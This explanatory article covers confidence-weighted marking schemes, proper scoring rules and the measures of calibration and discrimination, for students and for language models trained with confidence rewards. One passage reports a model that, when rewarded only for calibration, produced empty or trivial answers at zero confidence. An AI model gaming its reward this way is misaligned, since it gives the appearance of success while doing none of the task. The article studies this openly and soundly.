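# Confidence-weighted grading and self-knowledge in students and language models

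## What confidence-weighted grading is and what it is meant to train

Confidence-weighted grading is any marking scheme in which the mark for each answer depends on both whether it is right and how sure the answerer said they were. Greater confidence raises the mark for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. Teachers have used such schemes on and off for most of a century, mainly with true/false and multiple-choice tests. Since 2025, AI researchers have trained language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with rewards that work in much the same way.

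Annick Bricaud won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. A student asked who won it might half remember the name Lisa Levin from a lecture, write it down and mark it as a low-confidence answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, the same question. The original version also answered Lisa Levin, with a confidence of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version trained with rewards only for right answers named Laurence C. Smith and gave its confidence as 100. A version also rewarded for well-judged confidence named a David W. Schiedek, with a confidence of 0.25.

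All four answers are wrong, so ordinary marking gives each of them zero. Confidence-weighted grading penalizes the student's "low" answer and the model's 0.25 answer lightly, and the other two more heavily. Nobody can tell from a single answer why the model gave 0.25. Something inside it may have tracked the weakness of this particular answer, or training may have made it tend to give low figures on questions that look obscure. The same doubt applies to the student, who might tick "low" whenever a question asks for a name.

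### The London scheme

The clearest example of the method is the scheme from University College London (UCL), now called certainty-based marking. After each answer, the student picks a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3.

| Confidence level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| 2 (mid) | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
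| 3 (high) | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

A blank scores 0, so an answer at level 1 can never score less than a blank. The last column follows from the marks, and it means that students cannot expect to gain by overstating or understating their confidence. Gardner-Medwin explained in *Confidence-Based Marking* that the levels have numbers because words such as "certain" and "very sure" mean different things to different people. The imagined oceanography student scores 0 for answering Lisa Levin. Someone who gave the same name with 95% confidence would choose level 3, lose six marks, and need two right answers at that level to recover them.

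The idea is much older than UCL's version. *The Use of Confidence Testing in Objective Tests* (Echternacht, 1971) reviewed about forty years of confidence testing and described it as a way to get more information out of each test item. A student may get a multiple-choice question right through knowledge or luck, and a confidence rating helps the examiner guess which. But the rating is only useful if students have no reason to bluff. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) described scoring systems in which students at any level of knowledge get their highest expected score if and only if they honestly report their degrees of belief.

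Other authors wanted confidence-weighted grading to improve measurement, but Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist who introduced the London scheme in 1994, wanted it to teach. Gardner-Medwin argued in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* (1995) that students need to know which of their answers they can rely on, and that universities seldom give them practice at judging this. The first software therefore showed the mark straight after each answer. It also let students change an answer before committing to a confidence level, because thinking about how sure they are can change their minds.

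Several London medical schools shared that software. UCL had used the scheme in practice exercises and extended it to parts of its medical exams in 2001. Gardner-Medwin later counted 17 such exams in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. In 2006, *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College*, by Gardner-Medwin and Curtin, reported that students at more than 30 UK universities were using the practice site, though teachers elsewhere had been slow to adopt the method. Moodle, the free software that many universities use to run online courses, now offers the scheme with the same marks. According to Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, it shows students their percentage of right answers at each certainty level when they finish and warns them if they tend to overestimate or underestimate themselves.

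### What advocates claim for it

Advocates say the scores are fairer because ordinary marking gives a lucky guess the same credit as knowledge. They also say the scheme makes students think. Finding a good reason to doubt an answer helps a student as much as finding a good reason to trust it, so students have an incentive to check their answers. In a UCL evaluation, 67% of students rated the scheme useful or very useful, and one said "it can be quite a shock to get a -6".

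The most ambitious claim is that practice teaches students to judge better what they know. This is now often taken for granted. *Certainty-based marking in multiple-choice assessments in physiology*, which reports a recent trial with first-year medical students, starts from the premise that the scheme improves self-assessment and awareness of one's own thinking.

The claim that confidence-weighted marks are fairer and the claim that the scheme improves self-knowledge need different evidence. A mark could be a fairer measure even if students learned nothing from the scheme, whereas the claim about self-knowledge requires evidence that students change. UCL's first figures show how easily the two can be confused. Over seven weeks before their exams, medical students worked through a bank of 376 true/false questions in physiology. Their answers were right 56% of the time at level 1, 71% at level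 2 and 83% at level 3, each within the range where that level is the best choice. On average, these students judged their confidence well. But they took part by choice, and Gardner-Medwin had no comparison group, so the scheme may have made them good judges or they may already have been. Gardner-Medwin leaned towards the second explanation for most of them, reporting little sign that many medical students were badly wrong about their confidence overall.

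### Three things that may improve, and honesty

A student's mark under such a scheme can rise because the student has more knowledge of physiology, better calibration, or better discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. For example, about 70% of the answers a well-calibrated student gives at 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates the student's right answers from the wrong ones.

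Knowledge tends to affect the score far more than the other two do. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) ranked 31 language models on grade-school science questions, once by the London marks and once by plain accuracy. The two rankings correlated at 0.95, where 1 would mean the same order. Rankings by plain accuracy before and after a rewording of the test's instructions correlated at 0.93. A high confidence-weighted score is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless someone removes the effect of accuracy.

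Moodle has a correction of this kind. A student who gets 80% right and gives every answer the same suitable confidence level averages 1.2 marks a question. If another student with the same accuracy averages 1.5, Moodle converts the 0.3 difference into a bonus of three percentage points. The bonus still combines calibration and discrimination. It may be negative because a student cannot tell good answers from bad, or because the student can but sets every confidence level too high.

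Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*, distinguish the confidence a student reports, the probability of being right that the student perceives, and the true probability. A report is honest if it matches the perceived probability and calibrated if it matches the true one. In their example, two students each have a 90% chance of being right on every question of a 20-question test. One believes the chance is 90% and reports that, while the other believes it is 80% and reports that. Both are honest and know the same amount, but the second is miscalibrated and has an expected score of 12.7 points, compared with 13.4 for the first.

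Honest overconfidence arises just as easily. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin noticed that students were too confident on questions with several options. They suggested that a student may correctly rule out all but two or three options, feel sure because of that, and carry that confidence over to a guess between the rest. Such a student would be reporting their confidence honestly. When Karlsson and Lunander tried their own scheme on 126 statistics students, one student's average stated confidence was 49 percentage points above their share of right answers and another's was 28 points below, but neither gap alone shows that the student lied.

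Confidence reports can also be calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a student knows from past tests that they get about 70% of true/false questions right, and writes 70% beside every answer. They are perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Karlsson and Lunander split each exam score into knowledge and what they call self-awareness, which they define as the points a student loses through misjudged confidence levels. This student loses none, so self-awareness in this sense measures calibration but not discrimination.

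In tests by Damani and colleagues, a model rewarded only for correctness during training got about 91% right on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. It stated a confidence between 85% and 100% on every question, as it did on every other test. This happened to be close to its accuracy here, with an average gap between the two of only 0.09. But its right answers were no more likely than its wrong ones to have the higher confidence. The usual measure of this is AUC, and the model scored 0.50, which means no discrimination. A model also rewarded for good confidence had a much larger gap on the same questions, 0.30, but an AUC of 0.73. Someone comparing calibration alone would therefore have trusted the first model, even though only the second model's confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

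Near-constant confidence also occurs in practical use. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports an experiment in which three companies' models marked student work and rated their confidence in each mark from 0 to 100. Claude's ratings clustered around 60, GPT's around 77 and Gemini's around 88, with little spread. Claude's confidence was unrelated to the size of its marking errors, while GPT and Gemini tended to make slightly larger errors when they reported higher confidence. The researchers left the confidence ratings out of their analysis.

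### From marks to rewards

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, assigning probabilities to what might come next and picking from them. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. When the model receives a question, it uses its weights to turn the text into successive layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Activations can carry information that never reaches the written answer, though they are not beliefs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which activations helped predict whether a model's statements were accurate. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property such as correctness from the activations.

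Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, which teaches it the patterns of language and many facts. They then refine it, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example responses and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to write similar ones. Damani and colleagues did this for one of their models with 500 worked mathematics problems, for which another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written comments on what was uncertain in each solution. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a formula gives each one a score, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more common. This score is called the reward, but it is only a number that the training procedure uses.

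Tests of language models have commonly given 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam with no penalty for errors, where an unsure student does better by guessing than by leaving a blank. They propose changing how the field's main tests are scored so that models no longer lose marks for admitting uncertainty.

Damani and colleagues kept the training reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but subtracted the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and that score. A right answer at full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. By this formula, the wrong answer about the Jerlov Award given at 0.25 confidence would lose about 0.06, and the one given at 0.95 would lose about 0.90. The London marks also rise with confidence for right answers and fall with it for wrong ones, in three steps.

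### Drawing out a belief and training one

The formulas look similar but work differently. A student reads the marking rules before the test and then chooses how to respond. Shuford and colleagues' theory applies to this situation, in which a student already has some degree of belief, wants marks, and earns the highest expected score by reporting that belief honestly.

Researchers can put a language model in roughly the same position. *Check The Scoreboard* changed only the instructions and the marking for the 31 models it tested. Most of the models chose high confidence on the easier question sets and moved towards low and middle levels on graduate-level questions. That shows some response to difficulty, but an outsider reading the same questions could probably have made the same adjustment.

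In reinforcement learning, the model need not see the reward formula. Training uses the formula to adjust the model's weights, which produce the answer, the confidence figure and the activations behind both. So a rule designed to elicit an existing belief now changes whatever produces the report. Training might strengthen an internal signal that tracks the model's own errors. It might also attach better numbers to an existing signal, or teach the model which sorts of question call for a low figure. Any of these changes can raise the reward, because it depends on the confidence figure and whether the answer is correct.

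Training can even change the answers. In one run, Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration and applied that reward to everything the model wrote. The model soon produced empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so it was perfectly calibrated but got nothing right. Their main formula removes this incentive by also rewarding correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that limited data and imperfect training can still leave a model trained with this reward miscalibrated, so developers have to check its calibration on questions it did not train on.

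The contrast between students and models has limits, because practice changes students too. UCL gave its students a mark after every answer for that purpose. A student might learn over a term that they usually do badly on questions about kidney function, and choose level 1 for all of them, without getting any better at telling which of their kidney answers are wrong. But if the teacher announces new penalties, the student can still change their choices before the next question. An instruction may or may not override a habit that reinforcement learning has trained into a model.

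## How a marking scheme makes honest confidence pay

Under the London scheme, a student's expected mark on a question, meaning the average over many such questions, depends on the confidence level they choose and their probability p of being right. At level 1, a right answer earns 1 mark and a wrong answer earns nothing, so the expected mark is p. At level 2, a right answer earns 2 marks and a wrong answer loses 2, so the expected mark is 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2. At level 3, a right answer earns 3 marks and a wrong answer loses 6, so the expected mark is 3p − 6(1 − p), or 9p − 6.

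| Chance of being right | Level 1: p | Level 2: 4p − 2 | Level 3: 9p − 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.80 | 2.55 |

Level 2 earns more than level 1 on average when p, the probability of a correct answer, is above 2/3, where 4p − 2 = p. Level 3 earns more than level 2 when p is above 4/5, where 9p − 6 = 4p − 2. At p = 0.75, level 2 earns an average of 1 mark, while levels 1 and 3 each earn 0.75. A student who answers by tossing a coin and claims level 3 loses an average of 1.5 marks per question.

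The student can find the same thresholds by considering one level at a time. Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds one mark if the answer is right and subtracts two if it is wrong, so it raises the expected mark when the odds of being right are better than 2 to 1. Moving from level 2 to level 3 adds one more mark or subtracts four more, so it raises the expected mark when the odds are better than 4 to 1.

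### Setting the penalty

In many exams, students choose only whether to answer. A right answer earns 1 mark, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L marks. A student with confidence p in an answer therefore expects p − (1 − p)L marks for giving it. If the examiner wants students to answer only when their confidence is above t, the expected mark must be zero at p = t, which gives L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 mark for a threshold of 50%, 3 marks for 75% and 9 marks for 90%. At t = 0 there is no penalty, so guessing can never lower a student's mark. Kalai and colleagues object to this kind of scoring in tests of language models.

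Universities that use negative marking often deduct 1/(k − 1) of a mark for a wrong answer on a question with k options. This is the same formula with t = 1/k, so a blind guess earns nothing on average. But guessing still helps a student who can rule out an option. With four options the penalty is a third of a mark, and a student who rules out one and guesses among the other three expects to gain a ninth of a mark.

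The steps of the London scheme follow the formula too, since t/(1 − t) is 2 when t is 2/3 and 4 when t is 4/5. Karlsson and Lunander in effect replaced the steps with a continuous scale. Students could report any confidence x from 1/k to 1, and a right answer earned x marks. A small increase in x therefore raises the reward by the same amount, and it must raise the penalty by x/(1 − x) times that amount to keep students honest. Adding up these increases gives a mark for a wrong answer of x + ln(1 − x) plus a constant, where ln is the natural logarithm. They chose the constant so that a student who knows nothing and reports 1/k has an expected mark of zero.

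On a four-option question, a wrong answer loses 0.24 marks at 50% confidence, 1.45 at 90% and 3.66 at 99%. At 100% the formula gives an infinite penalty, which no exam could use, so Karlsson and Lunander set that penalty at 5 marks. This slightly weakens the incentive to be honest, because a student who is 99.3% sure does a little better by claiming certainty.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if the expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals the answerer's real probability of being right. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The London scheme is proper but not strictly proper, because it marks an answer held with 81% confidence the same way as one held with 99%.

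By the mid-1960s, researchers in Japan, Europe and the United States had independently found such rules. Shuford and colleagues derived the exact condition a rule must meet on questions with two options, and gave a method for producing an almost unlimited number of rules that meet it. They also showed how to adapt these rules to questions where students supply their own answers. *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy* (Harrison, Ross and Swarthout, 2026) traces the idea of using such rules in tests to this work and to the probability theorists Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. De Finetti's 1965 paper dealt with partial knowledge. A student who can rule out three of five options knows more than one who can rule out two, even if both pick the same wrong answer. Savage, writing in 1971, cared most about education. In a passage that Harrison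 and colleagues quote, he hoped that people might learn from early childhood "to assay the strengths of their own opinions", and complained that ordinary tests encourage them to confuse belief with certainty.

The Brier score is one of two common proper rules. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome, so the penalty is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. If the student believes the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is fixed once the student has chosen an answer, and the first is zero only when c = p, so the student minimizes the expected penalty only by reporting their confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from their reward.

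The logarithmic rule gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The highest possible score is zero, for a right answer at full confidence or a wrong one at none. As c rises, the expected score changes at a rate of p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it, so the expected score again peaks at c = p. The rules differ most at the extremes, because the Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. The London marks look like a rough version of the logarithmic rule. For true/false questions, Gardner-Medwin plotted the six possible marks against the logarithm of the probability that the student had in effect given to the correct answer, and they fell close to a straight line.

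Sewell (2023) identified all the smooth marking rules that make it best for students to report their confidence truthfully and give them a reason to answer correctly. The Brier penalty alone doesn't give them that reason, as Damani and colleagues found when they rewarded only calibration.

A proper rule may still give students only a weak incentive to report their exact confidence. Under the Brier score, misstating confidence by ten percentage points adds just 0.01 to the expected penalty. Under Karlsson and Lunander's rule for four options, a student with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.47 marks for saying so and 0.43 for saying 90%. Claiming 100% lowers the expected mark to −0.20. Students therefore have good reason to avoid large exaggerations but very little reason to avoid small ones.

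### A rule that rewards exaggeration

Some schemes that look just as sensible are not proper. In *Confidence and Competence with Mathematical Procedures*, Foster (2016) gave 345 pupils in English secondary schools ten questions on negative numbers. Beside each answer, pupils wrote a whole number from 0 to 10 to show how sure they were. Their total was the sum of the numbers beside right answers minus the sum of those beside wrong ones. The teachers' script included an instruction for pupils to write 5 if they were 50% sure.

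If a pupil writes the number c and has probability p of being right, the expected mark is cp − c(1 − p), or c(2p − 1). When p is above 50%, the expected mark rises with c, so the best number to write is 10. A pupil who is 60% sure expects 1.2 marks for honestly writing 6 and 2.0 for writing 10. Below 50%, the best number is 0. At exactly 50%, every number earns the same on average, so the pupil in the teachers' example had no incentive to write 5. The flaw is that each extra point of confidence always gains or loses one mark, while a rule that rewards honesty has to make each extra point riskier than the last.

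Here are the expected scores under three rules for someone with a 60% chance of being right. Only the comparison within each column matters.

| Stated confidence | Brier (as a deduction) | Logarithmic | Foster's linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.250 | −0.693 | 1.0 |
| 60% | −0.240 | −0.673 | 1.2 |
| 80% | −0.280 | −0.778 | 1.6 |
| 100% | −0.400 | unlimited loss | 2.0 |

Foster describes the rule as "designed to incentivise the eliciting of truthful confidence ratings", but a student who writes 10 for every answer more likely right than wrong, and 0 for everything else, will beat an honest student with the same knowledge. Sewell's analysis, which Foster's work inspired, finds that honesty is not the best strategy under this rule, and Karlsson and Lunander make the same criticism of a similar scheme from 1997. The 2016 paper correctly explains that the London marks reward truthful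 ratings, then adopts the 0 to 10 scale because pupils are familiar with a maximum of 100. Foster (2021), in *Implementing Confidence Assessment in Low-Stakes, Formative Mathematics Assessments*, adds in a footnote that other rules are possible and that this one was chosen for simplicity. The paper also claims that students cannot "game" the scores in the long term by consistently overstating or understating their confidence. This is partly right, since students lose marks by understating their confidence in a probable answer or overstating it in an improbable one.

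The pupils in the 2016 study mostly didn't exploit the flaw. Their average confidence was between 6 and 7, broadly in line with their results, probably because they were new to the scheme and did what the teacher told them. But 34 commented that their confidence ratings had lowered their score, and many of those wished they had put 10 for the answers they got right. One pupil had all ten answers right and scored 66 out of 100. Some of this regret is hindsight, and pupils would feel it under the London marks too. Foster took pupils' plans to give different ratings next time as a sign of insight into their own reliability, but they may equally have been working out that the rule rewards writing 10. That possibility matters more for the 2021 trial, which found no effect on attainment, because some of its classes used the rule for much longer than a single lesson.

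### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs assume someone who wants the highest expected mark, understands the scale and has a probability in mind to report. Researchers have worked hardest on helping people understand the scale. Karlsson and Lunander spent 15 minutes explaining their scheme and handed out a table of penalties. Harrison and colleagues displayed the payoffs on screen and updated them as people adjusted their reports, because they thought this was better than expecting people to grasp a formula or trust an instruction to be honest.

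People may not have an exact probability to report. One of Foster's pupils objected that you can't really put what you are thinking into numbers. Under the London scheme, a student only has to judge whether the chance of being right is below 2/3, between 2/3 and 4/5, or above 4/5. Even under a proper scoring rule, a student who sincerely overestimates that chance has no reason to report a lower figure until losing marks changes the student's mind.

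### When a pass matters more than the marks

Students often care about passing or getting a top grade, and extra marks may mean little to them. A student might need two more marks for a top grade and have one question left, with a 55% chance of being right. Under the London scheme, level 1 has the best expected mark but is worth too little to reach the grade. Level 2 gives the student a 55% chance of reaching it, and so a good reason to overstate their confidence.

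*Cutoff Point in Multiple Choice Examinations using Negative Marking* (Karlsson and Lunander, 2025) works through two cases on a test of 20 true/false questions. A right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses one, and the pass mark is 13. One student is certain of five answers and has no idea about the other 15. Answering only the five would mean failing, so this student's best plan is to guess at 14 of the 15, which gives roughly a 3% chance of passing. Another student is certain of 13 answers and 80% sure of the other seven. Answering those seven would add about four marks on average but bring roughly a 3% risk of failing. This student should leave them blank, and the examiner will then underestimate how much the student knows.

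They reply that an examiner who sets a pass mark may need only a test that passes the right people, not an accurate estimate of each student's knowledge. Negative marking and counting right answers do this about equally well when a student is similarly sure of every answer, but negative marking does better when confidence varies more from question to question. It picks out the right people less well when students misjudge how likely they are to be right, and overconfidence does more damage than underconfidence.

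Karlsson and Lunander's trial of continuous marking had no pass mark, but it gave bonus points by rank, from five for the top fifth of students to one for the bottom fifth. A student who expected to finish near the bottom could claim 100% confidence in every answer with little to lose. The proof that honest reporting maximises expected marks doesn't cover this case, because the bonus depended on rank.

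### Caution

Risk aversion has the opposite effect. Under the London scheme, a student with an 85% chance of being right would average 1.65 marks at level 3 and 1.40 at level 2. A cautious student might still choose level 2, giving up a quarter of a mark on average to reduce the possible loss from six marks to two. The examiner can't distinguish this choice from lower confidence.

Harrison and colleagues explain that, under a quadratic rule like the Brier score, risk-averse people report probabilities for a yes-or-no event that are closer to 50% than they believe. The distortion is smaller when they spread their confidence over many options, and disappears when they are certain of one. Murad, Sefton and Starmer (2016), in *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?*, compared plain self-reports with a method that finds the sure payment people consider as good as a bet on their own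 performance. In the self-reports, people were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. The betting method showed underconfidence in general, and adjusting for people's attitudes to risk reduced this underconfidence but didn't eliminate it. So paying people according to their confidence can introduce a bias that simply asking them would not.

Researchers disagree about whether this rules out penalties. Budescu and Bo (2015), in *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, concluded from a mathematical model that any penalty for wrong answers is harmful, and that it hurts risk-averse students most. Karlsson and Lunander describe a student who is disadvantaged both by her caution and by underestimating herself. She answers only when she feels more than 60% sure, but answers she thinks are 60% likely to be right are really 70% likely. They also cite modelling by Espinosa and Gardeazabal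 that reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Budescu and Bo's. It found that the best penalties are fairly high, because the unfairness to cautious students is minor compared with the guesswork that penalties remove. Both conclusions depend on assumptions about how students respond to risk, so neither is conclusive about real exams.

Studies of actual choices differ on the direction of the bias. In earlier research on a certainty-based scheme, students understated their certainty when they were likely to be right and overstated it when they were likely to be wrong. Karlsson and Lunander's statistics students did the reverse. But Karlsson and Lunander compared stated confidence with accuracy, so their results can't distinguish a taste for risk from an honest mistake about what one knows.

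One remedy is to measure each person's attitude to risk separately and correct for it, as Harrison and colleagues did using choices between lotteries. That is feasible in a laboratory but hard to imagine before a school test. The London scheme has a simpler protection, since even a very cautious student can answer at level 1 instead of leaving a blank.

### Men and women

If women are more cautious than men on average, penalties for wrong answers could lower their marks for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Assessing engineering students with multiple choice exams* (De Laet, 2016) cites research in which women left more questions blank under such penalties. But a penalty for guessing need not produce a gender gap. The paper also cites a study of life-science students that found no gender bias under elimination marking, where students get credit for ruling out wrong options.

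Gardner-Medwin's early London data give little sign that women were much too cautious, although they chose level 3 for only 31% of questions and men chose it for 58%. The men also knew more, with 71% of their answers right compared with 64% for the women. The two groups were about equally accurate at each confidence level. At levels 1, 2 and 3, men were right 56%, 71% and 82% of the time, and women 57%, 72% and 85%. If the women had been much too cautious, they would have been right noticeably more often than the men at each level. The clearest overconfidence was among the men. However, the data came from anonymous practice sessions, 77 by men and 30 by women, which didn't count towards anyone's exam mark.

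Gardner-Medwin later reported no evidence of gender bias among students who had practised with the scheme. *Certainty-Based Self-Assessment in Higher Education* (2024) found no gender differences among 258 students who used certainty-based marking to test themselves over a semester. Practice may well help, but self-testing is weak evidence of how people behave when a wrong answer could lower their grade.

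Among Foster's pupils, boys got 6.1 questions right on average and gave an average confidence of 6.8, while girls got 7.0 right and gave 6.6. Only the boys' gap was statistically significant. Under the linear rule, overstating confidence raises the expected mark on every answer that is more likely right than wrong. Much of the boys' overconfidence would therefore have earned them extra marks. Karlsson and Lunander, by contrast, found that women were more overconfident than men at high confidence levels. They suspect this was because the women in their sample had lower scores overall.

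Harrison and colleagues gave university students 36 visual puzzles from a standard intelligence test, each with eight possible answers. Some students had to put a single token on one answer. Others could divide 80 tokens among the eight and were paid by a quadratic rule. Putting all 80 on the right answer earned $2, putting them all on a wrong one earned nothing, and spreading them evenly guaranteed $1.13. The option to spread tokens raised earnings overall, and it helped women more than men. The researchers conclude that women were better at knowing when they were unsure and at expressing it, and that ordinary scoring had hidden this ability.

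Their payoffs also favour caution in a way that ordinary negative marking does not. A student who cannot solve a puzzle earns $1.13 for certain by spreading the tokens evenly, but an average of 25 cents by guessing blindly with a single token. Most of the gain in earnings came from roughly the last dozen puzzles, which were the hardest. As Harrison and colleagues acknowledge, someone who has a hunch but dislikes risk may also spread tokens evenly. The women's advantage could therefore reflect better judgement of their own answers, a greater willingness to take the safe payment, or both.

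## How to tell better self-knowledge from better-stated confidence

Suppose three students each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Student A writes 70% beside every answer. Student B writes 90% beside 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% beside the other 50, of which 25 are right. Student C divides the questions into the same two groups as B, but writes 99% where B wrote 90% and 80% where B wrote 50%.

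| Student | ECE (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

B does at least as well as the others on every measure. A and C are harder to rank because C has the worst Brier score of the three, but its figures would help a teacher decide which answers to check, while A's would not.

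### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten of them. In each group they compare the average confidence c with the share of right answers a, and ignore whether the difference is positive or negative. They then average these differences, counting larger groups for more:

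ECE = average of |c − a|

A and B have no gap in any group. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that stating one's overall accuracy every time, as A does, is enough for a perfect ECE. C is 9 percentage points too confident on one pile and 30 points too confident on the other, which gives an ECE of about 0.20.

ECE also depends on accuracy. Someone who always states 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.10 on a test where they get 90% right and 0.40 on one where they get 60% right. Similarly, the model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for correctness had an ECE of 0.09 on everyday reasoning questions and 0.37 on HotpotQA, a harder set that requires facts from several paragraphs. If training makes an overconfident model more accurate, its ECE will fall even if its stated confidence stays the same on every question.

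ECE also depends on the choice of groups. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, scored one confidence signal on 842 questions and got an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen groups and 0.034 with ten, so small differences between published figures mean little.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and a little algebra separates them. By the same steps as for a single answer, the average penalty in a group of answers with stated confidence c and a share a right is

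(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The term a(1 − a) is smallest when the answers in the group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Its average over all the groups equals ā(1 − ā) minus the average of (a − ā)², where ā is the overall share of right answers. Putting these together gives

Brier score = average of (c − a)² − average of (a − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The three parts measure calibration, discrimination and accuracy. The discrimination part, which forecasters usually call "resolution", is large when some groups have many more right answers than others.

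| Student | Calibration part | Discrimination part (subtracted) | Accuracy part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| B | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.170 |
| C | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.219 |

C loses slightly more from poorly calibrated figures than C gains by sorting the questions well, so C ends up behind A. Writing 90% instead of 99% and 50% instead of 80% removes the calibration penalty and makes C identical to B, even though C has learned nothing new about any answer.

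The same arithmetic applies to a language model under Damani and colleagues' reward, which subtracts the Brier score. With accuracy fixed, a model like C would gain 0.049 per question by correcting its two confidence figures, while a model like A would gain only 0.040 by learning to sort its answers as B does. C would even gain 0.009 if it stopped sorting its answers and gave 70% confidence for every one. A rising reward is therefore poor evidence that a model has become better at recognising its errors.

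The discrimination part depends on how someone sorts their answers into confidence groups, not on the figures they attach to those groups. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that it equals the variance of the confidence figures after replacing each one with the share of right answers in its group. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) describe a student who gives 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. By their own formula, her discrimination, which they call resolution, is already as high as it can be, because one group contains only right answers and the other only wrong ones. Yet they suggest that more widely spaced figures would improve it.

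Expected calibration error (ECE) is closely related to the calibration part of the Brier score. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes ECE as the version that averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of their squares. Squaring gives large gaps more weight relative to small ones.

The accuracy part of the Brier score makes comparisons risky. It is 0.25 for someone who gets half the questions right and 0.09 for someone who gets 90% right. Lower scores are better, so the better-informed person has a big advantage from the start. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) warns that this part is comparable only within one model and one set of questions. If training changes a model's accuracy, its Brier scores from before and after training are also hard to compare.

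That work also notes that the split is exact only when every answer in a group has almost the same confidence. With ten groups, the Brier score computed from the parts differed from the true score by 0.003 to 0.006 for the models' stated confidence.

Reporting calibration and discrimination separately can reverse a conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence, after recalibrating it, with how often the model gave the same answer when asked ten times. Stated confidence had about half the expected calibration error (ECE) of answer consistency, but only half the discrimination and a worse Brier score.

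### AUC

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. B has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,125 pairs and lower confidence in 125, and the other 850 are ties. B's AUC is therefore (1,125 + 850/2)/2,100, or 0.74. A's pairs are all ties, which gives an AUC of 0.50.

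AUC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so B and C have the same AUC. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme example of someone who says 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. That person has a perfect AUC, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled.

AUC can change even when judgement doesn't. If C rounded both figures to 90%, C's AUC would fall to 0.50. Similarly, a model that gives 95% confidence for every answer may have an internal signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If training makes its stated confidence reflect that signal, its AUC will rise even though the signal hasn't improved. Researchers can check for this by training a probe on the model's activations before changing the model.

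Accuracy also affects AUC. Fleming and Lau explain why with the example of someone who guesses at random between two options. This person is right only by chance, so nothing could distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. An easier task gives people more evidence to judge by. Under the standard theory of two-choice tasks, a person who used all of their evidence when rating confidence would have an AUC of about 0.66 when 69% of their answers were right, and about 0.80 when 84% were right. Their AUC would rise even though they judged their evidence perfectly in both cases.

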